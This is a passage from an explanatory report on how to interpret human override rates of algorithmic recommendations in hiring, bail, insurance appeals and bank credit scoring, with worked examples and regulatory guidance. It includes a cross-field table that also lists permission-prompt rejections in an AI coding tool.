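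The scaling doesn't fully remove the effect of the applicant pool. A manager who fills one job at random will almost certainly have an exception rate of 100% if the pool has 100 yellows and one green, and 0% if it has 100 greens and one yellow. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also adjust for the size and colour mix of each pool. The exception rate averaged 22% and varied widely between managers.

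A high override rate could have two explanations. A manager may learn things in an interview that the test missed, and hire a yellow applicant because he is better than the green ones. Or she may prefer people who share her hobbies, or overrate her ability to read character. Both kinds of manager make more exceptions, but the first should end up with better workers and the second with worse ones.

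Hoffman and colleagues used job tenure to decide between the explanations. Turnover was expensive for these companies because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The test partly predicted tenure. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. When a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

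Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, hires stayed about 6% less time when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points. The test also lengthened tenure less at locations with more exceptions, by about 25% where the exception rate was average but only about 9% where it was one standard deviation higher.

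This comparison between managers doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants would have done. A more direct check is possible because some green and yellow applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same location in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be chance. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

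The managers might have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for more productive workers. Output per hour was available for about a quarter of the hires, and managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers.

A bigger problem is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down and she hired a yellow one, she appears to have made an exception. Managers with unattractive jobs to fill would then seem to make many exceptions and also lose workers quickly, even if they followed the test. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem. The result also held for pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager was less likely to run out of willing green applicants.

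Exceptions predicted worse hires in these companies, but override rates were a poor guide to the quality of the bail judges. These results may not hold elsewhere. The hiring managers filled simple jobs and did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a manager's private impressions may be more useful when the work is complex.

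### Hiding the recommendation at random in Dane County

Both studies relied on existing differences between people. A court can learn more by deciding at random whether the judge sees the recommendation. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. A formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court.

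The software produced a recommendation in every case, but judges saw it only in about half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the number of cases in which the judge and the recommendation differed, which yields these rates:

| | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
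| Differed when it was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Differed when it was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge ordered cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An ordinary log would contain only the right-hand column, and its override rate of 24.5% would not show how much the recommendations influenced judges. The left-hand column shows that judges would have agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them. Seeing them changed the decision, on balance, in fewer than one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed. In Allegheny County, the default seemed to sway staff in about half of such cases. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

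The random assignment also gets around selective labels. Suppose the only outcome that matters is whether a defendant misses court. A judge makes a mistake if she grants a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or orders cash bail for someone who would have come anyway. Courts can count only the first kind. Let R be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and miss court, C the share who get cash bail, and B the share who would miss court if everyone got a signature bond. Then B − R of the defendants with cash bail would have missed court, and the rest got cash bail needlessly, so:

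Share of wrong decisions = R + C − (B − R) = 2R + C − B

Nobody knows B, the number of defendants in each group who would miss court if all were released on signature bonds. But because chance decides which cases come with a recommendation, B is about the same in both groups and cancels out when we subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. Suppose that judges order cash bail for 250 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and that 150 defendants miss court after a signature bond in the group without recommendations, compared with 140 in the group with them. If B is 200, the judges make 350 mistakes without recommendations and 330 with them. If B is 250, they make 300 and 280. Either way, the recommendations prevent 20 mistakes. This method works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing could affect how they behave.

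Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation left their error rate about the same. They also estimated how the recommendations would have done with no judge. Nobody ran the court that way, so the method gives a range. Following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. By the precision formula, more than half of the judges' overrides were therefore right on those two measures, if both kinds of mistake count equally. In the version published in 2025, they also report that a large language model would have done worse than the judges. Both analyses use interim data from the trial.

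This result is compatible with the bail study, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies make different comparisons. The Dane County software recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges ordered it for about 25%, and much of the software's disadvantage came from recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. A judge who agreed with the software's ranking of defendants but was more lenient would have made fewer mistakes. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to remove the advantage of leniency. So a judge can be right to override a recommendation that is too harsh and still assess risk less accurately than the algorithm.

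The result also depends on how bad each mistake is considered to be. A county that considers a new violent crime far worse than needless cash bail might prefer the software's harsher recommendations. The type of bail is also an imperfect measure of who was jailed, since some defendants paid cash bail and went home, while others stayed in custody despite a signature bond because another authority wanted to hold them.

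### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

Few patients appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, and those who do are not typical. So when an algorithm helps make these decisions, the share of appealed denials that the insurer later reverses is not the algorithm's error rate, though critics sometimes quote it that way. A high share is still a reason to look closer.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, and 1,000 of the denials are wrong. Patients are more likely to appeal a wrong denial, because their doctors encourage them or their case is obviously strong. For simplicity, suppose also that every appeal against a wrong denial succeeds and every other appeal fails. The table shows what happens if the insurer makes appealing easier.

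| | Appealing is hard | Appealing is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 1,000 wrong denials | 200 | 400 |
| Appeals against the 9,000 right denials | 90 | 900 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all denials that are wrong | 10% | 10% |

The algorithm is equally accurate in both columns, but the reversal rate falls by more than half. An insurer could therefore raise its reversal rate by making appeals so tedious that only patients with very strong cases persist, or lower it by inviting everyone to appeal.

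If 200 of 290 appeals succeeded and nobody has checked the other 9,710 denials, the share of wrong denials among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. The reversal rate among appeals could also be lower than that share, because very ill patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal, and some may pay for the treatment themselves or go without.

A reversal does not always mean the first decision was a correctable error. The patient's doctor may send test results with the appeal that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer had, or the insurer may pay a small claim to avoid a dispute. If the person who hears the appeal defers to the same algorithm, they will uphold wrong denials, which will then count as correct. Wrong approvals don't show up in appeals, because patients appeal only denials.

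An insurer can estimate the error rate of its denials by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample, whether or not the patients appealed. A sample of 400 would give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true rate.

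## Is there a right override rate? Credit review and comparisons across fields

A target override rate looks most realistic in lending. Banks have used credit scores for decades and learn within a year or two whether most borrowers are keeping up with their payments. Many banks also limit how often staff may depart from the scores.

### Approving below the cut-off and declining above it

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank chooses a cut-off and by default approves applicants who reach it and declines the rest. An employee makes a low-side override by approving someone who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override by declining someone who scored above it.

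The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits in the United States and supervises many of the banks. Its *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners with text from 2007, defines three override rates. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declines. The overall rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of applicants.

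The FDIC also sorts overrides by reason. In an informational override, the bank learns something the score leaves out, and in an intuitional one, it relies on judgement instead of the model. A policy override follows a special rule for certain applications. If a bank declines everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score, each of these applicants who scored above the cut-off adds to the high-side override rate, even though nobody weighed the case. A lender with many such rules can have a high override rate and very little human review.

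The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shows in its examiner handbook *Credit Card Lending* how a bank might track overrides. The table condenses the handbook's invented example.

| Credit score | Approved | Declined | Approved loans that went bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 or higher | 650 | 60 | 1% to 3% |
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
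| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The OCC labels all of these decisions as overrides, but the numbers make sense only if they cover every decision in each score band. The OCC doesn't give the cut-off, but it is probably 650, because staff approve 89% of applicants just above that score and 15% of those just below.

On that reading, the high-side rate is 9.5% (110 of 1,160) and the low-side rate is 12.6% (72 of 572). The overall rate is 10.5%, and low-side overrides make up 6.4% of approved loans. A bank with a 10% limit would exceed it on the low-side and overall rates but not on the other two measures.

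The bank could also reduce its low-side rate by lowering the cut-off. With a cut-off of 625 and the same decisions, the rate falls from 12.6% to 7.4%, because the 60 approvals between 625 and 649 are no longer overrides. The 350 declines in that band now count as high-side overrides, which raises the high-side rate to 29%. A bank that limited only low-side overrides wouldn't notice this increase.

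A stated cut-off may not be the real one. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston notes that mortgage lenders approve many applicants who fall short of their written requirements, so the true minimum is lower. Some low-side overrides at such a lender are ordinary practice and weak evidence that anyone disagreed with the score.

### What repayment shows about each kind

A low-side override creates a loan, so the bank sees whether the borrower repays, but a high-side override creates no loan, so there is no repayment record. This is the selective labels problem again.

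The OCC suggests comparing low-side overrides with the loans just above the cut-off. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* uses the same comparison in its rule of thumb that low-side overrides should perform no worse than those loans. This is because the cut-off marks the point where lending stops being worthwhile. Suppose a bank earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,900 on a bad one, so it breaks even when 5% of accounts go bad. If it sets its cut-off at that point, it should approve people below it only if it can pick out those who are safer than their scores suggest.

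The staff in the OCC's example fail this test. In the band just below the cut-off, 8% of their loans went bad, compared with 5% in the band just above. Across all 72 low-side overrides, about eight loans, or 11%, went bad. If the bank gains $100 on each good loan and loses $1,900 on each bad one, those 72 loans would cost it almost $9,000.

These staff may still be good judges of risk. If 12% of loans to everyone who scored between 625 and 649 would have gone bad, the 60 people they approved were safer than average for the band, though not safe enough to be worth lending to. The 8% bad rate could also be partly chance, because it is only about five loans out of 60. If the true rate were 5%, five or more would go bad about 18% of the time.

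The bank has only indirect evidence on high-side overrides. FICO points out that if staff decline the right people, the remaining borrowers just above the cut-off will do better than the whole group would have done without overrides. Suppose 6% of borrowers who scored between 650 and 674 went bad before staff could override. In the OCC's example, 450 people now apply in that band, so 27 would have gone bad at the old rate. Staff decline 50, and 20 of the other 400 go bad. That suggests about seven of the 50 would have gone bad, or 14%, well above the 5% at which declining them pays.

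This estimate is fragile. If the old rate was 5%, the same calculation gives 2.5 likely defaulters among the 50, which is no better than declining people at random. A change in the economy could easily move the rate by one percentage point between the two periods.

Good high-side overrides also make low-side ones look worse. Low-side loans with a bad rate of 5.5% pass the comparison if the band above has a bad rate of 6%, but they fail if colleagues have lowered that band's rate to 5% by declining its riskier applicants.

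Missing repayment records also cause problems for the model. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the examiners' manual, describes how developers make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed, because lending to them to find out would cost too much. Overrides can distort these assumptions. Suppose staff approve ten of 100 low-scoring applicants because they know them to be reliable, and all ten repay. A developer who treats the ten as typical will conclude that low-scoring applicants are safe to lend to. The FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise both a model's results and later attempts to validate it.

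### How US bank supervisors treat overrides

Until April 2026, US bank supervisors' guidance on overrides was part of a general text on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued it in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The text advised banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment" (FDIC, 2024).

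A high override rate doesn't always mean that the overrides are correct. If staff override 20% of a model's recommendations and only 30% of those overrides are right, the bank would make fewer mistakes by following the model. It should focus more on the staff's judgment than on the model. If staff override only 2% and are right 90% of the time, the bank should find out what information they have that the model lacks.

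Successful overrides are good evidence that reviewers contribute something, but the agencies treated them as a reason to change the model, which would then need fewer overrides. Suppose loan officers often override the model to approve applicants whose only credit problem is an unpaid medical bill, and these borrowers repay well. The bank can change the model to ignore medical bills, and the override rate will fall because the reviewers were right. This doesn't work for every successful override, since some depend on information the model doesn't have, such as a letter from a new employer.

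The three agencies replaced this 2011 text on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't contain the word "override". It still encourages banks to use feedback from the people who work with a model, to monitor whether the model performs as expected, and to consider adjusting or rebuilding one that doesn't. A bank whose staff outperform its model when they override it therefore has the same reason as before to improve the model.

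The new guidance is also weaker. The agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, the OCC announced plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

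The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had found in banks. The OCC's list of withdrawn documents does not include its credit card handbook, although the handbook's footnotes cite two documents that are on the list.

The FDIC's manual is the most critical of frequent overrides. It describes a high volume of them as "equivalent to having no cut-off score" and warns that the bank may take on more risk than it can control. It allows for a temporary rise when a bank switches to a new scoring system and staff haven't yet learned to trust it.

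But the FDIC lists "extremely low or non-existent exception volumes" as a possible sign of risk, along with high or increasing volumes. Its exceptions are approved loans that break the bank's own lending rules, so they overlap with low-side overrides. The FDIC explains that when volumes are very low, the policy may be too vague to set clear limits, in which case almost any loan complies with it. A vague policy is a different problem from rubber-stamping, and an examiner who found no exceptions would have to read the policy to detect it.

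### Limits, and what a breach leads to

The OCC reports that banks generally limit both kinds of override, and the FDIC expects management to limit exceptions. Neither agency gives a number in these manuals. Each bank sets its own limits based on how much risk it wants to take.

A figure of 10% has nevertheless circulated among lenders. In *Question & Answer* (1999), a reader of *Compliance Action*, a newsletter for bank compliance staff, asked whether examiners look for discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. The newsletter replied that this was "the word on the street", at least for the OCC, but that the figure wasn't in the examination procedures and could change at any time. It advised lenders to start an internal audit at 5% or less.

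Banks rarely publish their override limits. One contributor to a bankers' forum, in the thread *Pricing and UW Exception Management for FL Purpose*, described a bank that replaced loan officers' judgement with automated underwriting. The bank allowed up to 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides during a six-month trial, then cut the limits to 10% and 5%. It compared the trial's loans with its expectations and gave its officers time to adjust. This is an anonymous account of a single bank, but it shows how a lender might set its limits.

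A breach of such a limit usually starts an inquiry. Compliance Action advised lenders to check which branches and loan officers make the overrides, and whether the pattern affects legally protected groups. According to the FDIC, a high volume of exceptions may lead management to reconsider how much risk it accepts, rewrite its policy, set new limits or permit different types of exception. The OCC says the volume and quality of overrides may justify moving the cut-off. If a bank responds by loosening its policy, its exception rate will fall while its loans stay as risky as before, and the FDIC tells examiners to assess the effect of these changes.

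Discrimination is the most serious problem a review of overrides can find. US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, and the OCC warns that excessive overrides may indicate discrimination. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* distinguishes frequent overrides, which suggest that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies, from inconsistent ones, which may mean that the lender treats similar applicants differently.

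A bank's overall override rate does not show whether staff treat different groups consistently. Suppose 600 White and 400 Black applicants score below a bank's cut-off, and staff approve 72 of the White applicants and eight of the Black ones. The low-side override rate, meaning the share of these applicants who are approved, is 8%. That is within a 10% limit, but the rate is 12% for White applicants and 2% for Black ones. Another bank that approves 15% of each group exceeds the limit but has no gap between groups. The first bank needs investigation more urgently, although auditors would have to compare applicants with similar files before concluding that it had discriminated.

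### The argument for a target rate

Banks' limits are ceilings, chosen to control losses. Someone who wants to measure the quality of review might go further and argue that each office should aim for a particular override rate:

1. The algorithm makes correctable errors in a known share of cases, e.
2. A perfect reviewer overrides those recommendations and no others.
3. So the ideal override rate is e.
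4. An office whose rate is close to e is therefore reviewing well.
5. So a regulator can judge review by how close the rate is to e.

The second premise and the conclusion drawn from it in step 3 are correct for any decision where the reviewer could catch every error. The problem is the first premise, because few organisations know e, and rechecking a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

Even if e were known exactly, chance would make the target unfair to individual reviewers. If e is 5% and perfect reviewers each see 100 cases, only about half will make between four and six overrides. The rest would miss a target of 4% to 6% because their files happened to contain too few or too many errors.

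Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because someone who overrides the right number of recommendations at random has the same override rate as a perfect reviewer. In the Seoul emergency department sample, the override rate almost exactly matched the share of irrelevant alerts, yet doctors overrode more than half of the relevant ones.

A fixed override target also goes out of date when the algorithm improves. Suppose a lender sets a target of 5% when its model is wrong in 5% of cases, and a new model then cuts the error rate to 1%. If staff still override 5% of recommendations, at least four in every five overrides will reverse a correct recommendation. At least 4% of final decisions will then be wrong, compared with 1% if the lender had no reviewers. If the lender followed the 2011 advice and learned from its successful overrides, its target would go out of date sooner.

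### Costs, and reviewers who are not perfect

The argument also depends on the reviewer being perfect. Suppose a model recommends approving 1,000 loans, and 38 of the applications contain forged payslips that a specialist would recognise. A loan officer can't tell which ones, but she notices that 100 of the files look odd. Of these, 20 contain forgeries, and so do 18 of the other 900.

If a bad loan costs the bank 19 times as much as a lost good customer, as in the earlier example, she should decline files when more than one in 20 is forged. One in five of the 100 odd files is forged, so she should decline them all, and her best override rate is 10%. If the two mistakes cost the same, she should approve all 1,000 files, and her best rate is 0%. The correctable error rate, 3.8%, is the wrong target in both cases.

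As with the benefits office, the threshold for overriding depends on the direction of the override. When a bad loan costs 19 times as much as a lost customer, a low-side override is worth making only if the applicant is more than 95% likely to repay. A single target rate for both kinds of override would push a careful officer to approve risky applicants or accept suspicious ones.

A target can also do harm by changing how reviewers behave. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 20, all of them correctly, which leaves 30 errors. Her manager tells her the target is 50 overrides, so she overrides another 30 at random. About one of these corrects an error and the other 29 create new ones. She now has about 58 wrong decisions, compared with 30 before the target and 50 with no review.

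### What remains of the idea

A weaker version of the idea survives these objections. An organisation could set minimum standards for its reviewers and work out which override rates are compatible with them. If reviewers must catch at least a share h_min of the errors and may wrongly override at most a share f_max of the right recommendations, then:

e·h_min ≤ O ≤ e + (1 − e)·f_max

The table shows the range when reviewers must catch 80% of errors and may wrongly override 5% of right recommendations.

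| Correctable error rate | Lowest possible override rate | Highest possible override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 72.0% | 90.5% |

Reviewers whose override rate is outside the range over a large number of cases have not met the standards. A rate inside the range does not show that they have, since a person who overrides 10% of recommendations at random falls inside the range for an error rate of 10%. The range is therefore useful for choosing which offices to examine first. It has to be updated whenever the algorithm, the cases or the reviewers' access to information changes.

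### Rates across fields

The table compares some of the rates from earlier sections with the lenders' rule of thumb.

| Field | What is counted | Override rate | Share of wrong recommendations | How people read the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission prompts that users reject | 3%, or 7% in an earlier Anthropic post | Unknown, but dangerous commands are rare | Users approve reflexively (Anthropic) |
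| Police risk scores in Spain | Scores that officers change | 5% | Unknown | Officers leave the decision to the system (Eticas) |
| Credit scores in the US | Departures from the score | Above 10% | Unknown | The lender isn't following its scores (Compliance Action) |
| Bail in a US city | Decisions against the recommendation | 18% | Unknown | Not a reliable guide to a judge's skill (Angelova and colleagues) |
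| Child welfare in Allegheny County | High-risk children screened out despite the default | 18% | Unknown | Supervisors regularly depart from the default (the county) |
| Drug alerts in hospitals and clinics | Alerts that doctors override | 46% to 96% | About 60% to 80% for a typical alert | Often alert fatigue |

Only drug alerts have even a rough error rate, because researchers read patients' records to find out which alerts were relevant. In the other fields, people interpreted the override rate without knowing how many overrides there should have been.

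Much of the difference in override rates between fields comes from what the software recommends. Claude Code mostly asks permission for steps towards something the user requested, so users should approve nearly all of them. A drug alert appears when a rule detects a possible danger, and most of the time the order is safe. If a hospital whose alerts are relevant 8.3% of the time adopted the lenders' 10% limit on overrides, its doctors could override at most 108 of 1,080 alerts. They would have to act on the other 972, at least 882 of which would be for sound orders.

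Readings of the same override rate also conflict. Eticas thought 5% was too low, while Compliance Action would have told a lender with that rate to start an audit, in case its staff were departing from the scores too often. Each reading makes sense given the concern behind it, abandoned victims for Eticas and arbitrary lending for Compliance Action, but we can't tell from either concern how many of the scores were wrong.

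No official body appears to have set a numeric range for how often people should override an AI system's decisions. The ICO gives no figure for "routinely" agreeing with a system, the published accounts of Colorado's rules mention none, and the US bank agencies give none in their 2026 guidance or in the examiners' manuals for credit cards. The closest to an official number is the 10% for credit score overrides that lenders attributed to OCC examiners in 1999, and the newsletter that repeated it warned readers not to rely on it.
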